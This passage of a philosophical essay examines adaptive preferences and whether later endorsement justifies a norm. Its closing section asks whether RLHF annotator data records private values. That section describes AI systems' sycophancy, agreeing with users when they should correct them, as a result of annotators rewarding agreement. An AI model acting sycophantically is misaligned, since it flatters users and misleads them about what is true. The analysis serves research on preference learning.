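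Khader's test has the same difficulty. If we list walking as a basic good, a contented wheelchair user counts as deprived, but if we list being able to get around the city instead, it depends on whether she can use the kerbs and buses. How we describe flourishing can therefore determine whether we judge her deprived before anyone has asked for her view.

Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, provide evidence that does not depend on such a list. In a 2007 study, Richard Lucas followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little. In 2008 Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used the same British survey as Lucas and estimated that people regained about half of the loss after a moderate disability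 and about 30% after a severe one.

The two studies differ on how much people adapt, but in neither did people adapt completely. This is some evidence that becoming disabled makes a lasting difference on average. It also counts against dismissing what disabled people say. Their answers did not return to the old level, as they would have if people adjusted their standards until any life seemed satisfactory.

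The figures can't show why satisfaction stayed low. Barnes argues that becoming disabled may involve difficulties, such as having to relearn skills or give up plans, that being disabled does not. Lost earnings, pain and other people's attitudes may also contribute. The panels followed people who became disabled, so they provide little evidence about people who have been disabled all their lives.

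It is hard to find a neutral judge of how bad a condition is, because even people who have lived with it can disagree. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues surveyed people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, and people whose colostomy had been reversed. They asked both groups how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without a colostomy. Former patients said they would give up more than current patients did. Both groups had lived with a colostomy, so inexperience can't explain the difference. Current patients may have come to terms with their condition, or former patients may remember it as worse than it was.

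### Unreachable goals and poverty

In 2020, Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent reported six experiments, with 1,304 participants in total, that tested whether people do what the fox did. In most of them, participants did a practice round of a cognitive test, and the researchers randomly told them that they had done well or badly. Those told they had done badly predicted that a top score on the real test would make them less happy than the other group predicted. But when everyone then received a top score, the two groups were about equally happy.

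This result supports the premise about welfare more directly than any of the philosophers' examples, because the participants who played down the goal were wrong about how much they would enjoy reaching it. But the equal happiness may have another cause, since people who had expected to fail may have had the extra pleasure of a surprise. The result also may not apply to a woman who gives up hope of an education, because she has years to build a different life, while the participants had cared about the test for only a few minutes.

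Evidence from outside the laboratory shows that deprivation lowers what people aim for. LibreTexts describes Tania Burchardt's research using a long-running study of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the option of staying in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they took it. Burchardt interprets this as a sign of adaptation. But teenagers from poor families might have wanted to stay on and decided that they had to earn money. In that case, Burchardt would be making the mistake Khader warns about, which is treating an obstacle as a preference.

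A natural experiment in India avoids much of this problem. A 1993 law reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, and in West Bengal officials chose the villages at random. In a 2012 study, Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues surveyed adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. Parents generally had higher ambitions for sons than for daughters. In villages where the post had been reserved for women in two elections, this gap was 25% smaller than in villages where it had never been reserved. The gap between boys' and girls' own ambitions was 32% smaller, and the gap in schooling had disappeared.

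The villages differed only by chance, so the earlier ambitions of these girls and their parents partly reflected the absence of women in power. The researchers found little sign that young women's job prospects had changed, which suggests that seeing a woman in charge was enough to raise ambitions. This matters for the land survey because what women say they want can depend on the examples they have seen as well as on the law.

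Tanguy Bernard, Stefan Dercon and colleagues found a similar effect in rural Ethiopia. They randomly chose some people to watch an hour of documentaries about others from similar backgrounds who had improved their lives. Six months later, the viewers had somewhat higher aspirations, had saved more and had enrolled more of their children in school. People who had watched ordinary television entertainment instead showed no such change.

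There is less support for the idea that poor people become satisfied with poverty. In 2016 Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi analysed data from 1985 to 2012 on almost 54,000 people in Germany. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and stayed low for as long as the poverty lasted. The result may not hold for the people Sen had in mind, who are much worse off than Germany's poor. But David Clark's 2009 review of research in development studies also found only limited support for the adaptation argument, and noted that the evidence was not always easy to interpret. People may also lower their aspirations without becoming content, as when someone stops hoping for a better job but is still miserable in the one she has.

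The evidence is thinnest on moral judgment, the aspect that makes Jayamma's case so striking. Nussbaum's account of the Andhra Pradesh women relies on conversations she had with them after the programme had taught them to see their situation differently. They may have described their earlier attitudes inaccurately, as many Stockholm residents seem to have done after they came to support the toll. They may also have said what they thought a visitor wanted to hear. A better study would ask women in several villages what they believe they are owed, then introduce such a programme in some of the villages at random.

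## Does later endorsement count in favour of a practice?

The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh told her they would not go back to how they had lived before the government programme. Reformers often appeal to such approval before anyone has given it. They argue that people would accept the new practice once it was normal, so the present objection is mere habit.

### Two arguments that undo each other

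With N as the norm in force and N′ as the proposed one, the reformer's argument is:

1. If N′ were in force, most people would come to endorse it.
2. So people object to N′ now only because they are used to N.
3. An objection that comes from being used to something carries no weight.
4. So the present objections give us no reason to keep N.

The first premise is a forecast, and such forecasts have a mixed record. Support for a toll doubled in Stockholm but hardly moved in New York. The second premise doesn't follow from the first. People may stop objecting because N′ turns out well, but they may also give up complaining or, as Kuran feared, forget objections that nobody voices any more. In the last two cases, the objections could have been good ones. The third premise is too strong, because people may have planned their work, homes and marriages around N and would lose something real if it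 went.

Opponents of reform can reply with a mirror image of this argument:

1. People who live under N′ endorse it only because it is in force.
2. Had N stayed in force, they would have endorsed N.
3. Endorsement that people would have given to either norm is no evidence for one over the other.
4. So later endorsement of N′ does not count in its favour.

The third premise is right, but the first two are rarely true of everyone, because some people judge a practice by its results.

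Each argument also supports conclusions that its users don't want. Suppose a city adopts a toll and its residents grow to like it. Someone who wants to abolish the toll can now use the reformer's argument and say that residents are merely used to the toll and would presumably get used to free roads again. The same reasoning therefore supports both introducing the toll and scrapping it. The mirror argument has a similar problem, because people who use it to dismiss future approval of N′ usually point to the present approval of N, which N could have produced in the same way.

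*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, 60.2% of the group with more reliable service chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. The groups may have differed in other ways, but it looks as if many customers would have preferred whichever service they had been getting. In Stockholm, majorities of similar size favoured the existing arrangement before and after the toll was introduced. Of the residents with an opinion, 66% opposed the toll just before it began and 68% supported it in 2011.

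We could try to break the tie by giving more weight to people who disagree with the norm they live under, since habit and pressure can't easily explain their views. In Stockholm, this gives nearly another tie, as 34% favoured a toll when there was none and 32% opposed it six years later. For slavery, the difference is enormous. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled at great risk, while Abraham Lincoln noted in the 1850s that nobody who wrote in praise of slavery asked to become a slave. But counting dissenters is only a rough guide, because their views may reflect their own interests. For example, some of the people who wanted a toll in 2005 may never have driven into the city.

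### What produced the acceptance

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a state must be able to justify its power to the people it rules, and that otherwise it merely dominates them. Their acceptance can't settle whether the state has justified its power, because people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise" (quoted in *The Basic Legitimation Demand*, 2015). He therefore added a critical theory principle, under which acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

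Read strictly, this principle excludes too much. Democracies make children attend schools that teach them to value democracy, so most citizens' acceptance of democratic government is partly a product of that government's power. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams asked instead whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. A woman who learns that her school set out to promote democracy may still find the case for it convincing.

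This version is more reasonable but harder to apply. Glen Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, explains that Williams's question is whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. Nobody can observe this counterfactual endorsement. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that the principle tests how people came by their beliefs, not whether anyone dominates them. If the subjects of a mild and fair king accepted him because of a legend they learned at school, they would fail the test even if he dominated nobody.

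The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin applied a similar idea to a person's own good. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he argues that nothing can make someone's life better unless he endorses it, so a state does not improve an atheist's life by forcing him to pray. He adds that the atheist's later gratitude would not count if the state had obtained it by making him less able to reflect on the change, as threats and brainwashing do. Dworkin allows some compulsion, such as parents making a child practise music, because she may later agree that it improved her life and has lost little if she doesn't.

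Dworkin's condition works best when someone deliberately produces the endorsement. But people often come to approve of a practice without anyone having planned it, because they infer what is right from what is common. They can reflect as well as before, and no one has threatened or deceived them, but they might have approved of the opposite practice just as readily. Dworkin's condition doesn't exclude this kind of approval, even though the mirror argument applies directly to it.

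### People who have tried both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that if all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one of them, and not because they feel they ought to, that one is the more desirable. We can apply the same test to practices. In 2005 few Stockholm residents had lived with a toll, whereas by 2011 most adults had lived both with and without one. Mill's test therefore favours the later verdict over the earlier one.

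But trying a new way of life can change the person who has to judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul begins *Transformative Experience* (2014) by asking readers to imagine being invited to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say they love their new lives and would never go back. They know both ways of life, as Mill required, but becoming vampires may have changed the standards they judge by.

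Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it and changes what you care about. Her main real-life example is having a child. Before you choose, you don't know what the new life would be like, and afterwards you judge it by values you did not have when you chose. She suggests asking whether you want to discover who you would become. That question may help someone considering parenthood, but it helps a city less, because some residents want to make that discovery and others would have to go along with them.

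Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, holds that people can imagine parenthood in advance. Even if they couldn't, she argues, a woman could rationally choose whether to have children by relying on what parents say about it. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. A father can reasonably be glad that his daughter exists, but it doesn't follow that he would have been worse off without children. People who have experienced both alternatives may also disagree, as current and former colostomy patients did about how bad life with a colostomy was.

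### Turning the proposal around

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to check whether an objection is mere habit without forecasting what people will think later. If someone believes that raising a quantity would have bad consequences overall, we ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they must explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They reason that when a quantity can vary widely, only a few of its values can be better than the values next to them, so it would be surprising if we were at one of them by luck.

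Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe method of making everyone more intelligent. Many people think the results would be bad, but hardly anyone wants to make the population less intelligent. Bostrom and Ord consider several ways to defend keeping intelligence at its present level, including that evolution has already found the best value, that change would be costly, and that the risks are too great. They think these replies can work in other cases. For example, the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement because switching would be expensive.

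A second version addresses the drawbacks of change. Suppose a poison in the water supply threatens to cause mild brain damage, and everyone takes a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they have ever been unless someone intervenes. If nobody thinks we should add more poison to prevent this, it is hard to maintain that greater intelligence would be bad.

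Adaptation is a serious problem for the simple version of the test. If people come to prefer whatever level they live with, every level may be best for the people used to it, so it is no coincidence that the present level suits them. Bostrom and Ord accept that emotional reactions to a change are among its consequences. The second version helps here too, because people who had adapted to their present intelligence should also want to stop it from rising.

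Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof. By their own account, the test applies only to quantities that vary continuously, so it is easier to apply to the size of a toll than to a rule about whom people may marry. It also assesses only consequences, so it doesn't address the objection that a practice violates a right. And an extremist who is consistent passes it. Bostrom and Ord note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children.

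### Power and moral belief

John Newton, the clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", had earlier been the captain of a slave ship. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a report on a lecture by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, explains that he was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade. He came to look back on what he had done with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. A defender of slavery could use the mirror argument to say that Newton had merely adjusted to a change in public opinion.

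Anderson (2015) answers by examining how opinion on slavery changed. She argues that power and social hierarchy bias people's moral beliefs, and that ordinary moral argument often fails to correct this. American abolitionists had little success appealing to the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us, because slaveholders could accept the rule and deny that it condemned slavery. She thinks it took organised resistance, including by enslaved people, to make others reconsider.

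*Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) suggests a way to judge a change of norm without assuming that the new norm is better. It argues that we have reason to think a change was progress if it came about through learning, either by reducing bias or through "experiments in living", in which people try out a different way of doing things. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) adds that such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help to design and interpret them. After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried systems of free labour. The freed people contested the terms, which helped to shape how others understood freedom.

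But we need some moral views to recognise a bias. A slaveholder would have denied that the enslaved had any right to help interpret the experiment, so insisting that they did already rejects part of his position. Anderson's test is therefore less neutral than it looks. It can still be useful, because many people who were undecided about slavery could agree that the slaveholder was a poor judge in his own case. It is also unclear how far the test extends beyond people who can speak for themselves. Animals can't organise or interpret anything, yet many countries have passed laws to protect them.

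### How much should the later view weigh?

We could give the later judgment some weight instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Richard Pettigrew (2018) proposes this for individuals in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He suggests that a person whose values will change should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves, and decide by a weighted average of how much each self values the outcome.

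In his example, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values police work at 2 and conservation work at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her future self will value police work at 18. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. Let w be the weight she gives to her future self, with the remaining weight going to her past and present selves. Then police work is worth

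(1 − w) × 2 + w × 18 = 2 + 16w

and conservation is worth 6 whatever the weight. If w is 1/5, police work scores 5.2 and she should choose conservation. If w is 1/3, it scores about 7.3 and she should join the police. The answer changes at w = 1/4, although no fact about either job has changed. If her future self would value police work at only 7, the threshold would rise to 4/5.

Much therefore depends on how the weights are set. Pettigrew suggests they should reflect how closely the selves are connected, for example by shared memories, sacrifices one has made for another, and similar values. A future self with very different values then gets less weight. He thinks this explains why someone who wants to leave part of his pension to charity may bind himself to do so, even though he expects to be less generous by the time he retires.

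If we applied this rule to a change of norm, later endorsement would count least when the new norm had changed people most. This is a moderate version of the mirror argument and has the same symmetry, because people who already lived under N′ could use the rule to give our values little weight. A new norm also affects people who are not yet born, who have no present self to compare with their later one.

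Pettigrew also criticises the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it", which Harman (2009) had examined in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. He imagines Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives a child now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there will be no risk. If she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she did not wait. She still should not conclude that she may as well conceive now. Nobody would have manufactured or forced her later gladness, so later endorsement can pass Williams's and Dworkin's tests and still fail to justify the choice.

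According to Pettigrew, this reasoning relies on the wrong comparison. He describes two pills that change how much a person likes different desserts. In a version with numbers added, she would rate lemon sorbet at 8 and chocolate ice cream at 10 after pill A, but the sorbet at 1 and the ice cream at 2 after pill B. She can have pill A with the sorbet or pill B with the ice cream. She will prefer ice cream either way, but she should clearly choose pill A, because a dessert she rates at 8 is better for her than one she rates at 2.

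The reformer makes the same mistake in asking whether people under N′ would prefer it to N. On Pettigrew's account, we should compare how good N′ would be for people, judged by the values they would have under N′, with how good N is for them, judged by the values they have under N. We can't learn this from the majorities in Stockholm before and after the toll, because each shows only which option people preferred at the time. The comparison requires measuring both sets of values on one scale, and Pettigrew acknowledges that some philosophers think this is impossible even for one person at different times.

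### The slave, the conditioned citizen and the smoker

Defenders of American slavery often claimed that the enslaved were content. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* cites the writer George Fitzhugh, who claimed that Northern workers lived worse than Southern slaves. Suppose an enslaved man sincerely tells a visitor that he is content. Williams would have a reason to discount the man's answer because his owner has power over him, and Dworkin would have another because the man is afraid. Anderson would add that the people reporting his answer benefit from it.

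Mill's test can be applied to slavery because many people experienced both slavery and freedom, and it supports the same conclusion. Solomon Northup was a free man in New York until kidnappers sold him into slavery in 1841, and after his release he published a book condemning it. Most former slaves were enslaved first and freed later, and very few tried to return. In interviews for a government project in the 1930s, some elderly former slaves spoke fondly of the old days. But most of the interviewers were white, and historians have found that interviewees criticised their former owners more freely to black interviewers.

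The reversal test is less useful here. A slaveholder who wanted neither more slavery nor less would have had to explain why the existing amount was right, but Fitzhugh defended slavery in principle for white workers as well as black ones, so the test could not show that he had status quo bias.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) presents a harder case. Its rulers design people in laboratories for their place in society, train them in their sleep to enjoy it, and supply a drug for any remaining unhappiness. The citizens sincerely approve, but their approval plainly fails Dworkin's condition and the strict version of Williams's principle. It might still pass Williams's later test. The conditioning is not very secret, and some citizens would probably keep their beliefs after a full explanation, because they have also been trained to be glad of their conditioning.

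In *Brave New World*, two characters have lived in both societies and so qualify as Mill's judges, but they disagree about which is better. John grew up on a reservation and is horrified by the World State. His mother, Linda, grew up in the World State, was stranded on the reservation for years and longed to go back. Each prefers the society they were raised in.

The rulers can even answer the reversal test, because they have tried changes and can claim to know that change makes things worse. They once populated Cyprus entirely with people from the highest caste, and within six years most of them had been killed in a civil war. When the rulers shortened the working day in Ireland, unrest and use of the drug increased. Anderson would object that the rulers designed these experiments, ran them on people they had already conditioned, and interpreted the results themselves.

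Suppose most people in a city oppose a ban on smoking in restaurants but come to support it within a few years. The state enforces the ban, but if people changed their minds because they liked eating in cleaner air, coercion did not produce their approval in the way Williams had in mind. They can still read the arguments against the ban and vote to repeal it, and most of them have eaten in restaurants under both rules. The German bistro suggests, on a small scale, that a legal ban does not by itself change the minds of the people who live under it. Under the reversal test, those who want neither a wider ban nor a narrower one would have to explain why the present boundary is right, and they may have a good reason, such as that smoke disperses outdoors.

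| Test | Contented slave | *Brave New World* | Smoking ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the power being justified produce the acceptance? | Discount it | Discount it, unless it survives a full explanation | Mostly count it |
| Did someone manufacture the endorsement? | Discount it | Discount it | Count it |
| What do people who know both prefer? | Discount it | They disagree | Count it |
| Would the opposite change be good? | No clear verdict | No clear verdict | Depends on the reasons for the present boundary |
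| Did power bias the process? | Discount it | Discount it | Count it if smokers and staff had a say |

The tests agree about the slave and largely agree about the ban, except for the reversal test, which examines objections to change more than approval of it. They agree less about the conditioned citizens, who are so widely content that their society has almost no dissenters.

Even in the easy cases, the tests settle only how much the endorsement counts as evidence. Discounting the slave's contentment does not show that slavery is wrong, and a smoking ban could be unjust even if most people have good reason to like it.

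### Discovery or a change of standards

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what later endorsement would be evidence of. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, people's approval is evidence about those truths, and the tests check whether something has distorted it. Huxley's citizens may be missing something valuable even if none of them could ever notice, and our own society may be making a similar mistake.

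Many realists regard the abolition of slavery as a discovery. Anderson (2013) notes in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* that the belief in a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century. But the historian Christopher Brown argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that abolition was not inevitable. People questioned slavery in many civilisations, yet a lasting and successful campaign against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such campaigns to have started independently.

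This doesn't refute realism, since people might discover a truth only once, especially when powerful interests oppose it. But it makes the consensus weaker evidence than it seems, because if most countries took the idea from one movement, they didn't reach it independently.

Relativists hold that a practice is right or wrong only by the standards of some society or person. On this view, the toll may have been wrong by Stockholm's standards in 2005 and right by its standards in 2011, and there was no further fact for either majority to discover. The tests would likewise express our own standards. We discount conditioned approval because we value thinking for ourselves, but Huxley's citizens don't value that, so they would see no reason to discount it.

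A relativist still has to say whose standards apply, since slaves and slaveholders lived in the same society but had different standards. This is harder when a society is choosing between norms, because its standards will depend on what it chooses. Philosophers who trace all of a person's reasons to her desires face a similar question about the future. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, says that some of them treat only current desires as a fundamental source of reasons, although he thinks future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions. A relativist must either count only current standards, and ignore what people will think after the reform, or also count future standards and assign weights like those that determined Aneri's choice of career.

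## Do the preference data used to train AI record what people privately value?

Companies that develop AI systems pay workers, called annotators, to say which of two AI outputs is better, and then train the systems to produce more of what the annotators chose. People treat the records of these choices, called preference data, as evidence of a population's values, as they do opinion polls. The company paying the annotators can see their choices, so the choices are closer to public endorsement than to private endorsement.

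### From a choice to a score

The standard way to train AI on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text from a large number of examples, and usually train it further on examples of good answers. They then show annotators a prompt with two answers and record which one each annotator prefers. They use these records to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for changing its behavior too much.

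To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If a share p of annotators choose A, the best-fitting lead is

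r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach treats each annotator's choice as a random draw from a whole population's preferences. Developers rarely check that assumption.

### How concealment reverses a majority

Suppose annotators compare a blunt answer to a political question (A) with a tactful evasion (B). Suppose also that 70% privately prefer A, but 40% of those report B because they think the company that ordered the data disapproves of A. Then only 42% of all annotators report A. The table compares this case with honest reporting and with random mistakes.

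| What annotators do | Share choosing A | Fitted r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 70% | +0.85 |
| 28% of labels flip at random | 59% | +0.36 |
| Four in ten of those who prefer A report B | 42% | −0.32 |

In both lower rows, 28 of every 100 labels are wrong. Random mistakes switch labels both ways, so they shrink A's lead but can't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong. Concealment switches labels only from A to B, so A would lose its majority if just 29% of its supporters reported B.

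More data does not correct this. Going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 would narrow the margin of error on A's share from 3 points to 0.3, but the estimate would stay at 42%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about annotators who work under sustained stress. If stress affects each person's choices differently, the effects average out, but if it pushes many people the same way, the error remains however many labels the company buys. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured the effect.

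The last step of training can also turn a narrow lead into near-unanimity. In theory, a language model that began by giving A and B equally often will end up giving B rather than A with odds of

exp((r(B) − r(A)) / w)

where w is the weight of the penalty for straying. If w is 0.1, the odds are 25 to 1, and the model gives the evasive answer 96% of the time. With honest labels, it would almost always have given the blunt one. Real training only approximates this formula, but it pushes in the same direction.

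### Four errors that look alike

An outsider who saw only the 42% could not tell that anyone had hidden a preference, because three other errors could produce the same figure.

| Source of error | How 42% could arise | What would help to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 70% prefer A, but four in ten of them report B to please the client | Hiding individual answers from the client |
| Absence of a view | Half have a view, and 70% of these choose A. The others have none, and 86% of them pick B because it is longer | Repeating questions, or allowing "no preference" |
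| Following instructions | 70% prefer A, but the guidelines favour B and four in ten of them apply the guidelines | Asking separately for the annotator's own view |
| Unrepresentative annotators | 70% of the public prefer A, but only 42% of the annotators do | Recruiting a representative sample |

An annotator who follows instructions instead of her own preference affects the data in the same way as one who conceals her preference, but she may not be making a mistake. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles an annotator might have. She might extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to decide, provide evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, or exercise some authority over the system as a representative of the public. In the first role, she ought to choose B if she thinks the designers would, and her choice misleads only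 someone who takes it for her own opinion.

Coyne's distinction also affects how companies should check annotators' work. Comparing their labels with the designers' answers makes sense if annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, but if they are there to represent the public, it penalises them for expressing views the designers don't share.

### Do annotators hide what they prefer?

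No study seems to have directly measured concealment among annotators, so the four in ten in the example is not an estimate. There is some reason to suspect it, because annotators may have the kind of audience that, according to Blair and colleagues, leads people to misreport. According to Liu and colleagues, companies usually control quality by having experts check annotators' work. An annotator who thinks her next contract depends on agreeing with the experts has a motive to guess what they would say. But the motive matters only where she expects them to disagree with her, and she is unlikely to worry about that when comparing two recipes.

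The closest experiments studied people who knew that their behaviour would train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had participants play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. The five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 people each and payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained anything.

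This shows that people may adjust their choices because of what an AI will learn from them, but not which choices reflected their values. They may have been trying to appear fair, or they may have cared about fairness all along and found it easier to act on when the stakes seemed larger than a few dollars.

Annotators could also misreport their preferences to influence the result, even if they fear no one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators differ in ways the data don't record, standard preference learning combines their choices by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks an option higher the more often it beats the others. If B is A's main rival, someone who likes A best, B second and C least can therefore help A by claiming to prefer C to B. The proof shows that annotators have this incentive, but not how many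 of them notice it or act on it.

Researchers could measure how much annotators conceal with the method Bursztyn and colleagues used in Pittsburgh. They would promise anonymity to a random half of the annotators and tell the rest that the client would review their choices. They could also run a list experiment if they could afford enough annotators. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applies list experiments to AI models, on the theory that models may also give strategic answers, but not to the people who label the training data.

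### Rating "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100

There is more evidence that some annotators have no settled view to hide. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked in two datasets for people who had contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people from many countries rated answers from AI systems. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points, on scales of about 100 points, in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

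In 44 of the PRISM cases, the items were identical. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", in which the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences that the person formed on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind.

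The count of non-attitudes is weak evidence about moral values, because the classification depends partly on content. Inconsistent scores for a routine greeting count as a non-attitude, while inconsistent scores on a contested topic usually count as a constructed preference. It is not very worrying that people have no firm opinion on how good a greeting is. The answer about Kanye West matters more, since the annotator could reasonably have seen it as balanced one day and evasive the next.

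PluriHarms tests whether wording affects judgments of harm. It included three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, but zero to a differently worded request for a plan to do much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a preference constructed from the wording, but the person may not have realised that the second request was also dangerous.

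They also found that the errors seem biased in one direction. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. High ratings could therefore make annotators look consistent, and removing inconsistent annotators would then mainly remove lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

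### Choices that annotators failed to recognise

Another test is whether people notice when they are told they chose something they had rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness", and first demonstrated it by secretly swapping photographs of faces that people had just chosen between. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the choices, Wu showed each worker the rejected answer as if they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. The workers noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

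That figure overstates how confused people were. In 69 of the 200 explanations, people who had not objected to the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They defended the substitute on its own merits in only 42, and most of the rest were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". People can also have a good reason for picking one of two unfamiliar texts and forget a moment later which one it was. More worryingly, the workers' original choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, when chance would have given 50%.

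The swaps came after the workers had chosen, so they did not corrupt any labels. To see what corrupted labels would do, Wu ran a separate simulation with HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. He flipped some of the labels at random and trained reward models on them. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model, and when 33% were wrong for a larger one. But with 30% of labels flipped, the share of comparisons in which the small model picked the preferred answer fell by only 4.5 points, so a developer who checked only this accuracy might not notice the damage.

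Flipping the 30% of labels on which the model had been least certain did far more harm than flipping the 30% on which it had been most certain. People are also most likely to have no firm view on close calls. But the simulation does not show how many real labels are wrong, and it does not test the effect of concealment, because its random flips go in both directions. Concealment would also be harder to detect, since if most annotators in the test data hid the same preference, a model that had learned the wrong answer would score as accurate.

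### Do annotators reward agreement?

AI systems often agree with users when they should correct them, a tendency called sycophancy. One explanation is that annotators prefer answers that agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three datasets. They had an AI grader score how far each answer endorsed what the user had claimed, then counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, and how often it was less agreeable. When they checked the grader against human judgments, the two matched about 92% of the time.

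| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

These gaps are modest, and some of the agreement was deserved. When the user had made a correct factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user had made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships, which a good answer would challenge, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some of these figures may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points, but the difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment is probably too large to be due to chance.

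The datasets differ in who chose between answers and what they thought they were doing. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who use its site. The workers who labelled HH-RLHF had to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The prompts differed too, so we can't say how much of the contrast comes from the instructions and how much from the people. But developers who trained on different datasets would get different accounts of what people value.

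Users of Chatbot Arena may sincerely enjoy hearing that they were right about a quarrel, so a preference for agreement doesn't show that they are concealing what they value. Their votes would then be honest but still a poor guide to whether they were right, or even to what advice they would want on reflection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these labels, so the gaps don't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

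### Replacing annotators with AI

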